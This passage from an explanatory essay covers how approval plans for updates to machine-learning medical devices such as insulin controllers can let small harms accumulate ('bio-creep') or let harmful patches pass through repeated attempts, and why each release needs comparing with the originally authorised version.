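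But only changes that somebody anticipated can be made this quickly. Waymo could hardly have listed the school-bus fault in advance. A plan could instead cover a class of fixes, such as stopping insulin earlier within a stated glucose range, but the broader the class, the harder it is to specify tests that are adequate for every fix in it.

Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the insulin plan allowed each release to increase time above 180 mg/dL by 0.5 percentage points over the previous release. Six releases could each pass and together add 3 points, or about 43 minutes a day. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials. In their simulations, it occurred regularly under simple approval rules that didn't control the rate of mistaken approvals.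 Rules that controlled this rate still allowed most of the useful changes.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a harmful patch will pass. If each harmful patch has a 5% chance of passing the test and a manufacturer tries ten, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The plan should limit the number of attempts or tighten the test with each one, and it should compare every release with the version the FDA originally authorised. The FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the combined effect of all the changes in a plan.

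Requiring a new submission for every change would not remove this risk. Manufacturers bring most insulin controllers to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, and may use the latest version as the reference for the next. Insulet compared its 100 mg/dL target with the version cleared in August 2024, which was a successor to earlier versions. An outside reviewer sees each step, but someone still has to compare the last version with the first.
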